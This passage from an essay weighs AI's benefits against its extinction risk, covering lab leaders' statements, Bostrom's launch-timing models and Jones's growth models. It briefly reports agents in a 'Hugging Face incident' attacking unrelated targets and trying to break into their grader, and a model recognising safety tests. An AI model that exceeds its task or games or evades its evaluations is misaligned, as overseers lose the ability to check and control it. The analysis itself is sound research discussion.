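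He writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, but he says several times that they might not. This is compatible with the odds he gave in 2025, since one could reasonably call a 75 per cent chance of success good.

In this argument, the benefits are what humanity could gain by surviving, and so a reason to try harder to survive. They don't make up for the danger, and they also make restraint more difficult. Amodei calls AI a "glittering prize", potentially worth trillions of dollars a year, and says this is why governments struggle to impose even simple limits.

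### What changed between January and September?

In January, Amodei thought it was unrealistic to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He argued that the recipe for building it is simple, so other companies would soon catch up if one held back, and authoritarian states would continue even if every democracy stopped. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, in which democracies could restrict exports of advanced chips to gain a lead of a few years over their rivals, then use part of that lead to work on safety.

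By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and this progress could eventually outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

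He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier labs give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

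Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares using them for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show many of the relevant faults, so he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could "greatly reduce the risk".

Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel), and so did Hassabis, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Slowing down is a way to reduce the risk, so their agreement is little evidence of whether any of them thinks the benefits would justify the risk that remains. Musk could support a slowdown without withdrawing what he reportedly said in 2024.

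The leaders' commercial interests make their statements harder to interpret. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. He may be sincere, and the outside evaluators are a real burden on his company. But a leading company can support a slowdown much more easily if it keeps its lead.

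### Is the risk like a roll of the dice?

In November, Amodei (2026) recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people had asked whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if building it meant rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He believed this was "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation", because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small.

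An example shows what he means. Suppose that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the whole industry develops it carefully, and a 45 per cent chance if it does not. If the industry is equally likely to be careful or careless, the overall risk is:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%

If better laws raise the chance of a careful industry to 80 per cent, the overall risk falls from 25 to 13 per cent, even though the technology is no safer. Anyone who treated the 25 per cent as fixed would overlook the most useful thing people could do, which is to make a careful industry more likely.

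One company controls only part of this, however. If Anthropic's example raised the chance of a careful industry from 50 to 55 per cent, the overall risk would fall only to 23 per cent, though that would still be a worthwhile improvement. Anyone asking whether the benefits justify building AI would have to use that 23 per cent rather than the 5 per cent that assumes everyone behaves well. Amodei is right that the risk can change, but people can still ask whether its level at any given time is acceptable.

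His wording allows for this, since he says that the question was "not just" whether to build AI but also how. He calls stopping infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. The benefits are therefore only part of his case for continuing, and he has not said that they would justify a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe.

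We can't infer that from his continuing to build AI, either. If rivals would carry on without Anthropic, closing the company would lose whatever influence it has and remove little of the danger. Someone who believed this might keep working on AI while wishing nobody had started.

### Has any leader named a risk at which he would stop?

Altman has come closest to saying whether the benefits outweigh the risk. He told Shontell that a 10 per cent risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is unacceptable, and that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and never would, though the article paraphrases him rather than quoting him. In Shontell's September account he went further, saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development.

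Taken literally, that would mean a threshold of zero, which no developer could meet because, as Amodei says, nobody can reduce a risk to precisely zero. Altman's working threshold must therefore lie between 0 and 10 per cent, but he has not said where. It could be Aaronson's 2 per cent, or it could be 9 per cent.

Altman's answer is surprisingly strict for someone who expects AI to cure all diseases. If success with AI were worth as much as humanity stands to lose, the break-even risk would be below 10 per cent only if an alternative were worth more than 80 per cent as much as success. Building the same technology more slowly might be such an alternative. Altman might also think that extinction would be a far greater loss than any cure could offset, or he might not be using expected value at all.

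Altman's threshold is also hard to apply because it covers a particular period, whereas Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent covered a whole decade. If the danger were equally great each year, a 10 per cent risk over ten years would mean about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Altman could accept this figure and still say that OpenAI had not crossed his threshold, even though the risk would reach 10 per cent by 2036. The danger could instead be concentrated in the next few years, while companies are still learning to control the technology.

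Hubinger's figure also covers AI from every developer, whereas Altman was speaking for OpenAI. Risks add up across competitors, as Häggström points out, so every lab could stay below 10 per cent while the combined risk to humanity was higher.

Altman seems to believe the actual risk is low. He said earlier that a loss of control felt very unlikely, according to News From The States, but he gave no number. Sunil reported that Altman has also said that no lab has solved alignment, and that he gets nervous when he hears that others think they have done enough to continue training. These beliefs are compatible, since an unsolved problem need not end in disaster. But without a number, nobody outside the company can check whether the risk he sees is below his own limit.

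Amodei gives a condition for stopping instead of a probability of catastrophe. He writes that he believes developers can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise is weaker than it may sound, because someone who believes safe AI is possible but expects the industry to get it wrong could continue without breaking it. In January he also wrote that much stronger action might eventually be necessary, but that this would depend on better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". He did not specify what that evidence would be.

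Altman has described a more gradual limit. He told Axios in September that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. A company with such a policy might never need to name a stopping point, because it would slow down whenever its safeguards fell behind. But the policy works only if the company can tell that its safeguards have fallen behind before something goes wrong.

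On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The two also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

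This is the clearest refusal by any of these leaders to trade human control for the benefits, but Altman and Brockman do not say here how much risk they would accept. Someone who would rather never drive again than lose a leg may still drive to work every morning, because that preference is between two certain outcomes and driving carries only a small chance of losing a leg. Similarly, Altman and Brockman could prefer a world without superintelligence to one without human control and still accept a 1 per cent chance of losing control.

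OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so it could indicate how capable a model is becoming. But two equally capable models could pose very different risks if they had different aims or safeguards. Before using perplexity to set a limit, the labs would still have to decide what chance of disaster they would accept at that level of capability.

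## How much risk would the benefits justify for people alive today, and would waiting be better?

Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about human extinction, measures both the benefits and the risks of AI in years of life. In a working paper, he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if they care only about how long and how well they live. He takes a person-affecting view, so he doesn't count people who don't yet exist, and he leaves out stranger questions such as whether AI systems matter morally. He also models superintelligence as arriving on a single day, though he says it could arrive more gradually.

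### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. For that reason he rejects some writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where a healthy person gains nothing by pulling the trigger and goes on living by refusing to play. He compares building it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once from the operation but has only months to live without it.

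However, the deaths Yudkowsky and Soares describe would happen all at once and leave nobody behind, while the deaths Bostrom describes happen one at a time, and people's children usually outlive them. This difference is irrelevant only if nothing matters except the length and quality of existing lives. The analogy also makes the choice seem more urgent than it is. The heart patient has months left, but the average person in Bostrom's model has 40 years and might sensibly wait for a better surgeon.

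But during a delay, people would die whom superintelligence might have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.8 per cent of the eight billion alive. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, or about 16 months of ordinary deaths. On a simple count of deaths, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 0.8 of a percentage point. This assumes superintelligence would end ordinary deaths immediately. If that took years, or if it prevented only some of them, a smaller reduction would be enough.

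### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If it is launched, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

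If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so the break-even risk is about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

The general version allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ be the share of people who die each year without superintelligence and m₁ the share who die each year with it. At a constant death rate m, the average person lives for another 1/m years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy when:

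x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Quality matters a great deal if people live for 60 years, but hardly at all if they live for 1,400. Bostrom said, in a reply on the forum where he posted the paper, that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

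The calculation assumes that everyone gets the treatment. The break-even risk would still be high if many people went without it, but not if only the very rich got it. One commenter on the forum version asked what would happen if the treatment went only to the world's 3,000 or so billionaires. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 80,000. If 1 per cent of people got the treatment, the break-even risk would be 25 per cent, and if half did, 94 per cent.

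The calculation also assumes that failure means death for everyone. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might spare some people, which would raise the tolerable chance of building one even further. Several commenters worried instead that it might keep people alive in conditions worse than death, which would lower the tolerable chance. Nobody knows which adjustment is larger.

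### How long is it worth waiting?

A patient can often postpone an operation, and Bostrom's next model lets humanity do the same. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is when the benefit of another year's research no longer exceeds the cost in lives. That happens when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

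Here r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (if the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g)). With 40 years of life left on average, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19 per cent. People should therefore launch at once if the risk is below 19 per cent, and otherwise wait until it falls to that level.

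The table combines these thresholds with a selection of Bostrom's waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
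| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who reran the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, a year's delay removes only half a percentage point of risk, while 2.5 per cent of people die in that time, so waiting isn't worth it. If the risk falls by 99 per cent a year, waiting is well worth it, but nearly all of the gain comes within the first year. The longest waits are justified at rates in between, when research reduces the risk fast enough to be worth waiting for but slowly enough to take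 a decade.

In the slow case, people launch early and accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction because they have little hope of making the system safer.

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, leads to much more caution. Binder weighs the danger of launching against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. In this model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance that a launch goes well equals the yearly background risk. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year and the risk from AI falls by 10 per cent a year, humanity should wait until the risk from AI is about 1 per cent, because another year would then remove only about 0.1 of a percentage point. Bostrom's threshold is 19 per cent because he counts the deaths of individuals, which happen all the time, whereas Binder counts the end of humanity.

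Bostrom's model also assumes too high a death rate. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, whatever their age, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people alive today are not close to death, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than his model implies.

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, using a death rate of 0.8 per cent in the same formula lowers the threshold from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the risk also starts at 20 per cent, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The actual best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but it would still be many times longer than Bostrom's eight months.

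### When later years count for less

The calculations so far give a year of life in the thirty-fifth century the same weight as next year. Most people don't think like that, so Bostrom adds three adjustments: a 3 per cent yearly discount on the future, a doubling in the quality of life after a successful launch, and a diminishing value for extra years.

Discounting has the largest effect. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, living for another 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life, and living for another 40 is worth about 18. This reduces the gain from 35 times the life at stake to less than twice as much.

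He accounts for the diminishing value of extra years with a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) of 0.26, taken from studies in health economics. The value of a life then rises with its length to the power of 0.74, so doubling the length makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. That would explain why people refuse the life-or-death coin flip. Someone with 40 years left would accept it only if heads left them with at least 102. People in such studies presumably had ordinary lifespans in mind, so the coefficient may be a poor guide to how they would value their nine-hundredth year. The acceptable risk also depends heavily on this coefficient in economist Charles Jones's growth models.

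The next table adds the adjustments one at a time. The break-even risks follow from Bostrom's assumptions, and the waiting times are his own figures for a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
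| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| And γ = 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

An ordinary discount rate more than halves the well-known 97 per cent figure. It changes the waiting times less, because they depend mostly on how quickly research reduces the risk.

A better future justifies hurrying only up to a point. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people facing a 50 per cent risk that fell by 10 per cent a year should still wait about three and a half years, because that life would be just as good and they would be more likely to reach it.

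A higher discount rate can favour either waiting or launching sooner. If the launch only lengthens life, a higher rate favours waiting, because most of the extra years are far away. If it also makes life much better, a higher rate favours launching sooner, because impatient people want the improvement soon. In the 50 per cent case, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality doubles.

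The risk at launch is still high. With all three adjustments and a starting risk of 50 per cent, launching on Bostrom's best date has a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and about a 4 per cent chance if it falls by 50 per cent a year.

### Why move quickly and then pause?

Researchers may learn more about safety once they have the dangerous system to study, because until then they have to work with weaker systems and theories. Bostrom expects a burst of progress when they can test the system and use it to help with the research, followed by slower progress as they run out of easy problems. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, by 25 per cent over the following year, by 5 or 10 per cent a year for the next five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that.

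On these figures, a short pause is very valuable because the risk nearly halves in the first 16 months. If the system existed today and launching it carried a 20 per cent risk, the best pause would be about 16 months, which would reduce the risk to about 10 per cent. The best pause would be 3.6 months for a 5 per cent risk and 6.3 years for an 80 per cent risk.

The same reasoning can favour speeding up the work that comes before the pause. Suppose that the system is five years away, that the risk would be 20 per cent if it arrived and launched today, and that it falls by 10 per cent a year until the system exists. These are the options:

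| Plan | Time until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace, no pause | 5 years | 12% |
| Normal pace, then pause for 3.6 months | 5.3 years | 8% |
| Rush, then pause for 16 months | 1.3 years | 10% |
| Rush, no pause | Now | 20% |

If developers could rush all the way, the third plan would be the best by Bostrom's measure, because it prevents four years of ordinary deaths and is only slightly riskier than the second. His slogan for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

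But the plan works only if companies do pause. They already have plenty of reasons to rush, and a company that has just built the most valuable technology in history will have strong reasons not to stop. If companies rush and then don't pause, they end up with the worst risk in the table. Bostrom says that any lead over competitors is a few months, so a leading company might manage the 3.6-month pause alone but probably not the 16-month one. In the model, haste does harm only by leaving less time for research, but a hurried company might also build a more dangerous system.

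The exact lengths of the pauses mean little, and Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the numbers. Many come out at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because he assumed that progress would slow down at those points. If the burst of progress lasted three years, the best pause would probably be longer. The more useful lesson is that a pause does the most good when researchers are learning quickly.

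### What could safety tests add?

Unlike the models above, Bostrom's last model assumes that people don't know how dangerous the system is. The risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk fails 20 per cent of the time.

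The seven risks average 50 per cent before any test. A single pass would lower the average to about 20 per cent, because the most dangerous systems rarely pass, and a single failure would raise it to about 80 per cent. People can launch early after several passes and keep working after failures, instead of fixing a date.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they lengthen the average delay from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. By his measure, the tests leave people slightly better off in both cases.

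These results depend on dangerous systems failing the tests. A superintelligence that recognised tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did, could pass them all, and each pass would make people more confident without good reason. Bostrom's tests are also too crude to distinguish reliably between a 10 and a 20 per cent risk, and many of his launches take place in about that range.

### What if medicine improves first?

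The longer people can expect to live without superintelligence, the less they lose by waiting for it. Bostrom suggests that if a treatment would soon cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people would still be alive at the end. In one scenario, a starting risk of 95 per cent justifies a pause of 6.3 years at today's death rate. The justified pause would be 24.7 years if ordinary medicine had reduced the death rate to the level that superintelligence would achieve.

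A commenter on the forum version fairly complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is without superintelligence. In his main results, he assumes that only superintelligence will make people live much longer. If narrower AI could slow ageing, the case for haste would be much weaker. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. But he thinks that new treatments would take years to reach most people, and that the first very powerful AI systems are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them, for example by making it easier to build biological weapons.

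### Who gains most from haste?

Averages hide a conflict between people with few years left to live and people with many. Under Bostrom's basic timing formula, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with 10 years left would want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years.

Like old people, those who are sick or have hard lives have more to gain and less to lose from an earlier launch of superintelligence, so they should prefer one if they think only of themselves. Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to helping the worst off, should want superintelligence sooner than people who weigh everyone equally if the worst off are mostly old, ill or poor. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though those countries have younger populations.

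Some argue that old people are not worse off, because they have already had more life. Bostrom answers with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but there is one dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks they have about equal claims to it, even though the 10-year-old has lived less so far.

The "full cup" view is a bigger threat to his conclusion. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little, because a life, like a cup, can only hold so much. A 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 would then gain no years that count, so only a better quality of life could justify a risk. The break-even risk would be 50 per cent if life became twice as good and zero if it stayed the same. Older people who have already lived that long would have little to gain or lose from a launch, so the young would have the stronger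 claim, and they would want to wait.

Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks that people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people still want to live, but it does not show that they would value several more centuries enough to risk everyone else's lives to get them.

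### Would the same reasoning allow killing most people?

Bostrom notes that the probability in the now-or-never model could also stand for a share of the population. One commenter objects with the example of a launch that would be certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 expected without a launch. By the model's measure this is an improvement, yet almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Bostrom's gamble even seems worse in one respect, because it has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody, whereas the surviving 3 per cent in the example could rebuild humanity.

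Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" on that basis. His later models add other considerations. He also said that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

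The first part of this reply is right about the simple model, but he writes in his abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which is a claim about more than life expectancy. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is also less helpful to a company that launches the system itself. The objection applies to the later models too. The commenter calculated that, if the risk began at 50 per cent and fell by 5 per cent a year, the basic timing model would favour launching when it reached 32 per cent, which is equivalent in expected deaths to the certain death of almost a third of humanity.

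### What about children and the future of the world?

Most people care about more than their own lifespans. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that they also want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue, and that they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world. He deferred the wish for humanity's survival to a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not written and says he may never write.

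That omission matters more than the others. Someone can hold a person-affecting view and still count this wish, because the people who have it are alive now. Another commenter calculated how much difference counting it would make. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people who care only about their own lifespans should wait eight months, and could then expect to live 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

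Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision, and does not claim that the view is correct. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" gave future generations enough weight to justify very long delays. Giving those generations even a small share of the votes could lengthen the waits considerably.

### Can the model guide policy?

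Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the date on which superintelligence arrives, and attempts to delay it could backfire. He lists 14 ways in which this might happen, including these:

- Governments pause too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Badly designed rules create paperwork without making AI safer.
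- Development moves to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects.
- States accuse one another of cheating, or build an oppressive system of surveillance to enforce the agreement.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress is sudden and dangerous when the pause ends.
- The world spends longer exposed to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and people never get the benefits.

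He finds a pause least worrying when a leading company uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends once a rival catches up. A government ban could last longer but would carry more of these dangers. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad but would be the most likely to become permanent.

One commenter objected that many items on Bostrom's list describe pauses that fail, and so aren't reasons against a pause that works. That is true, but governments have to choose between policies that might fail. The bigger problem is that Bostrom doesn't also list the ways rushing could backfire. Like a pause, a rush could intensify international competition, push AI work into the military or discredit the people who called for it.

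In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that Bostrom's disclaimers excuse him. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying would be right under a particular ethical view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and Bostrom has published the case for haste while postponing the analysis that might favour caution. Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions the consent of the people who would be put at risk.

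Häggström believes that most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. But his guess points to a weakness in the paper, which infers what people should want from studies of ordinary health decisions and includes no survey about this one.

Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery metaphor as a general argument for speed, without the assumptions behind it. Bostrom called this plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. Häggström said the thought of policymakers reading the paper gave him nightmares, and he worried in particular that it would encourage Amodei to press ahead. By September, however, Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Like Bostrom, he wanted to slow down when doing so would help safety research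 most, but he thought that time had already come.

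## What do economists' models of growth and extinction risk conclude?

Bostrom measures AI's benefits mainly in years of life, but lab leaders also promise wealth, and economists have standard ways of comparing extra wealth with a risk of death. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, applied these to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone and tries to maximise expected welfare. The risk this planner should accept depends mostly on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and on whether AI also lengthens lives.

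### What is a year of life worth?

US government agencies value each death a safety rule prevents at about $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. A 40-year-old American might live another 40 years, so each of those years is worth about $250,000. Jones puts the average American's consumption at about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth roughly six years of consumption.

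In the model, this multiple is:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the utility of living for a year with consumption c, where death counts as zero, and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) gives the value of a year of life in dollars, and dividing that by c gives its value in years of consumption.

### When should people switch the AI off?

Jones's simpler model lets the planner run a powerful AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI is on, and each year brings a risk δ of extinction. The planner chooses T to maximise the chance of survival times the utility of the consumption that survivors enjoy from then on:

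e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g. It also brings a probability δ of losing lives worth v(c) times consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so the planner should stop when:

v(c) = g / δ

Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar, so v rises and the AI doesn't run forever.

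Suppose that growth is 10 per cent a year and the risk is 1 per cent a year, a figure Jones made up for illustration. Then g / δ is 10, and the planner should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ, which here describes how fast extra consumption loses value. (Bostrom's 0.26 was for extra years of life, so it isn't comparable.)

If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Setting today's consumption at 1 gives v = 6 + ln c. v reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which is when people are about 55 times as rich as today. At 10 per cent annual growth, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

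If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7. By then, consumption has risen by only 57 per cent, the AI has run for 4.5 years, and the total risk of extinction is 4 per cent. If γ is 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2 per cent.

At an annual risk of 2 per cent, g / δ is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. This holds for any annual risk above 10 per cent divided by 6, or about 1.7 per cent. Near that threshold, a small error in the estimated risk can greatly change the result. With logarithmic utility, raising the annual risk from 1 to 1.5 per cent shortens the best run from 40 years to less than 7. Nobody can estimate the annual risk from AI that precisely, so the one-in-three result is a poor guide to how much risk anyone should accept.

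Slower growth, like greater danger, makes the planner less willing to accept the risk. If AI produced growth of 5 per cent instead of 10, the planner would refuse an annual risk of 1 per cent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason to expect the danger before the growth. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit economic growth until nearly all of them are automated, but an AI that excels only at software could help someone attack the financial system before then.

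The simple model also assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is turned off. Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, allows the economy to grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, these changes shorten the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, which reduces the total risk of extinction from about 31 to 14 per cent.

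### Why is even infinite wealth worth so little risk?

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. For γ = 2, Jones's utility function is:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Today's consumption, set at 1, gives a utility of 6, and infinite consumption gives 7. In the break-even formula, the benefit B is 1 and the loss L is 6, so p* = 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Someone with these preferences should refuse any greater risk of extinction, even for unlimited wealth.

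Ordinary growth lowers the break-even risk further, because it would bring people closer to the ceiling on utility even without AI. If growth without AI is 2 per cent a year, the break-even risk for immediate infinite consumption is 7.1 per cent when γ is 2 and 2.6 per cent when γ is 3.

With logarithmic utility, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

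### Why do cures matter more than wealth?

Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI lengthens lives. All the extinction risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With it, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, and the death rate may fall by half. The break-even risk is:

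δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with successful AI)

The table gives the results. The column for longer lives alone applies the same formula to a case Jones does not list, in which AI halves the death rate but growth stays at 2 per cent.

| γ | Faster growth only | Longer lives only | Faster growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
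| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% | 27% |

The value of faster growth falls sharply as γ rises, but the value of longer lives hardly changes. Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change a person's chance of being alive, so neither matters less as people grow richer. Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, describes the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption" in its summary of one of his lectures.

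Most of the result for longer lives comes from discounting. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 per cent a year, and the 1 per cent death rate has the same effect as another 1 per cent of discounting. At the combined rate of 2 per cent, a constant benefit is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly value. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5 per cent and raises the multiple to about 67. The break-even risk is 1 − 50/67, or 25 per cent.

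If γ is 2 or more, the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on AI's medical benefits. Even unlimited wealth would raise the acceptable risk only a few percentage points above what the cures alone would justify. If AI cut the death rate by a tenth instead of a half, the break-even risk with γ = 2 and fast growth would fall to about 10 per cent.

The model also assumes that without the dangerous AI, the death rate stays at 1 per cent for ever. If ordinary medicine or safer AI could achieve half the improvement, the break-even risk would fall from 29 to about 18 per cent, and if they could achieve all of it, to about 4 per cent. In Bostrom's model, too, the case for taking the risk weakens quickly if people can get the cures another way.

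### Whose attitude to risk should count?

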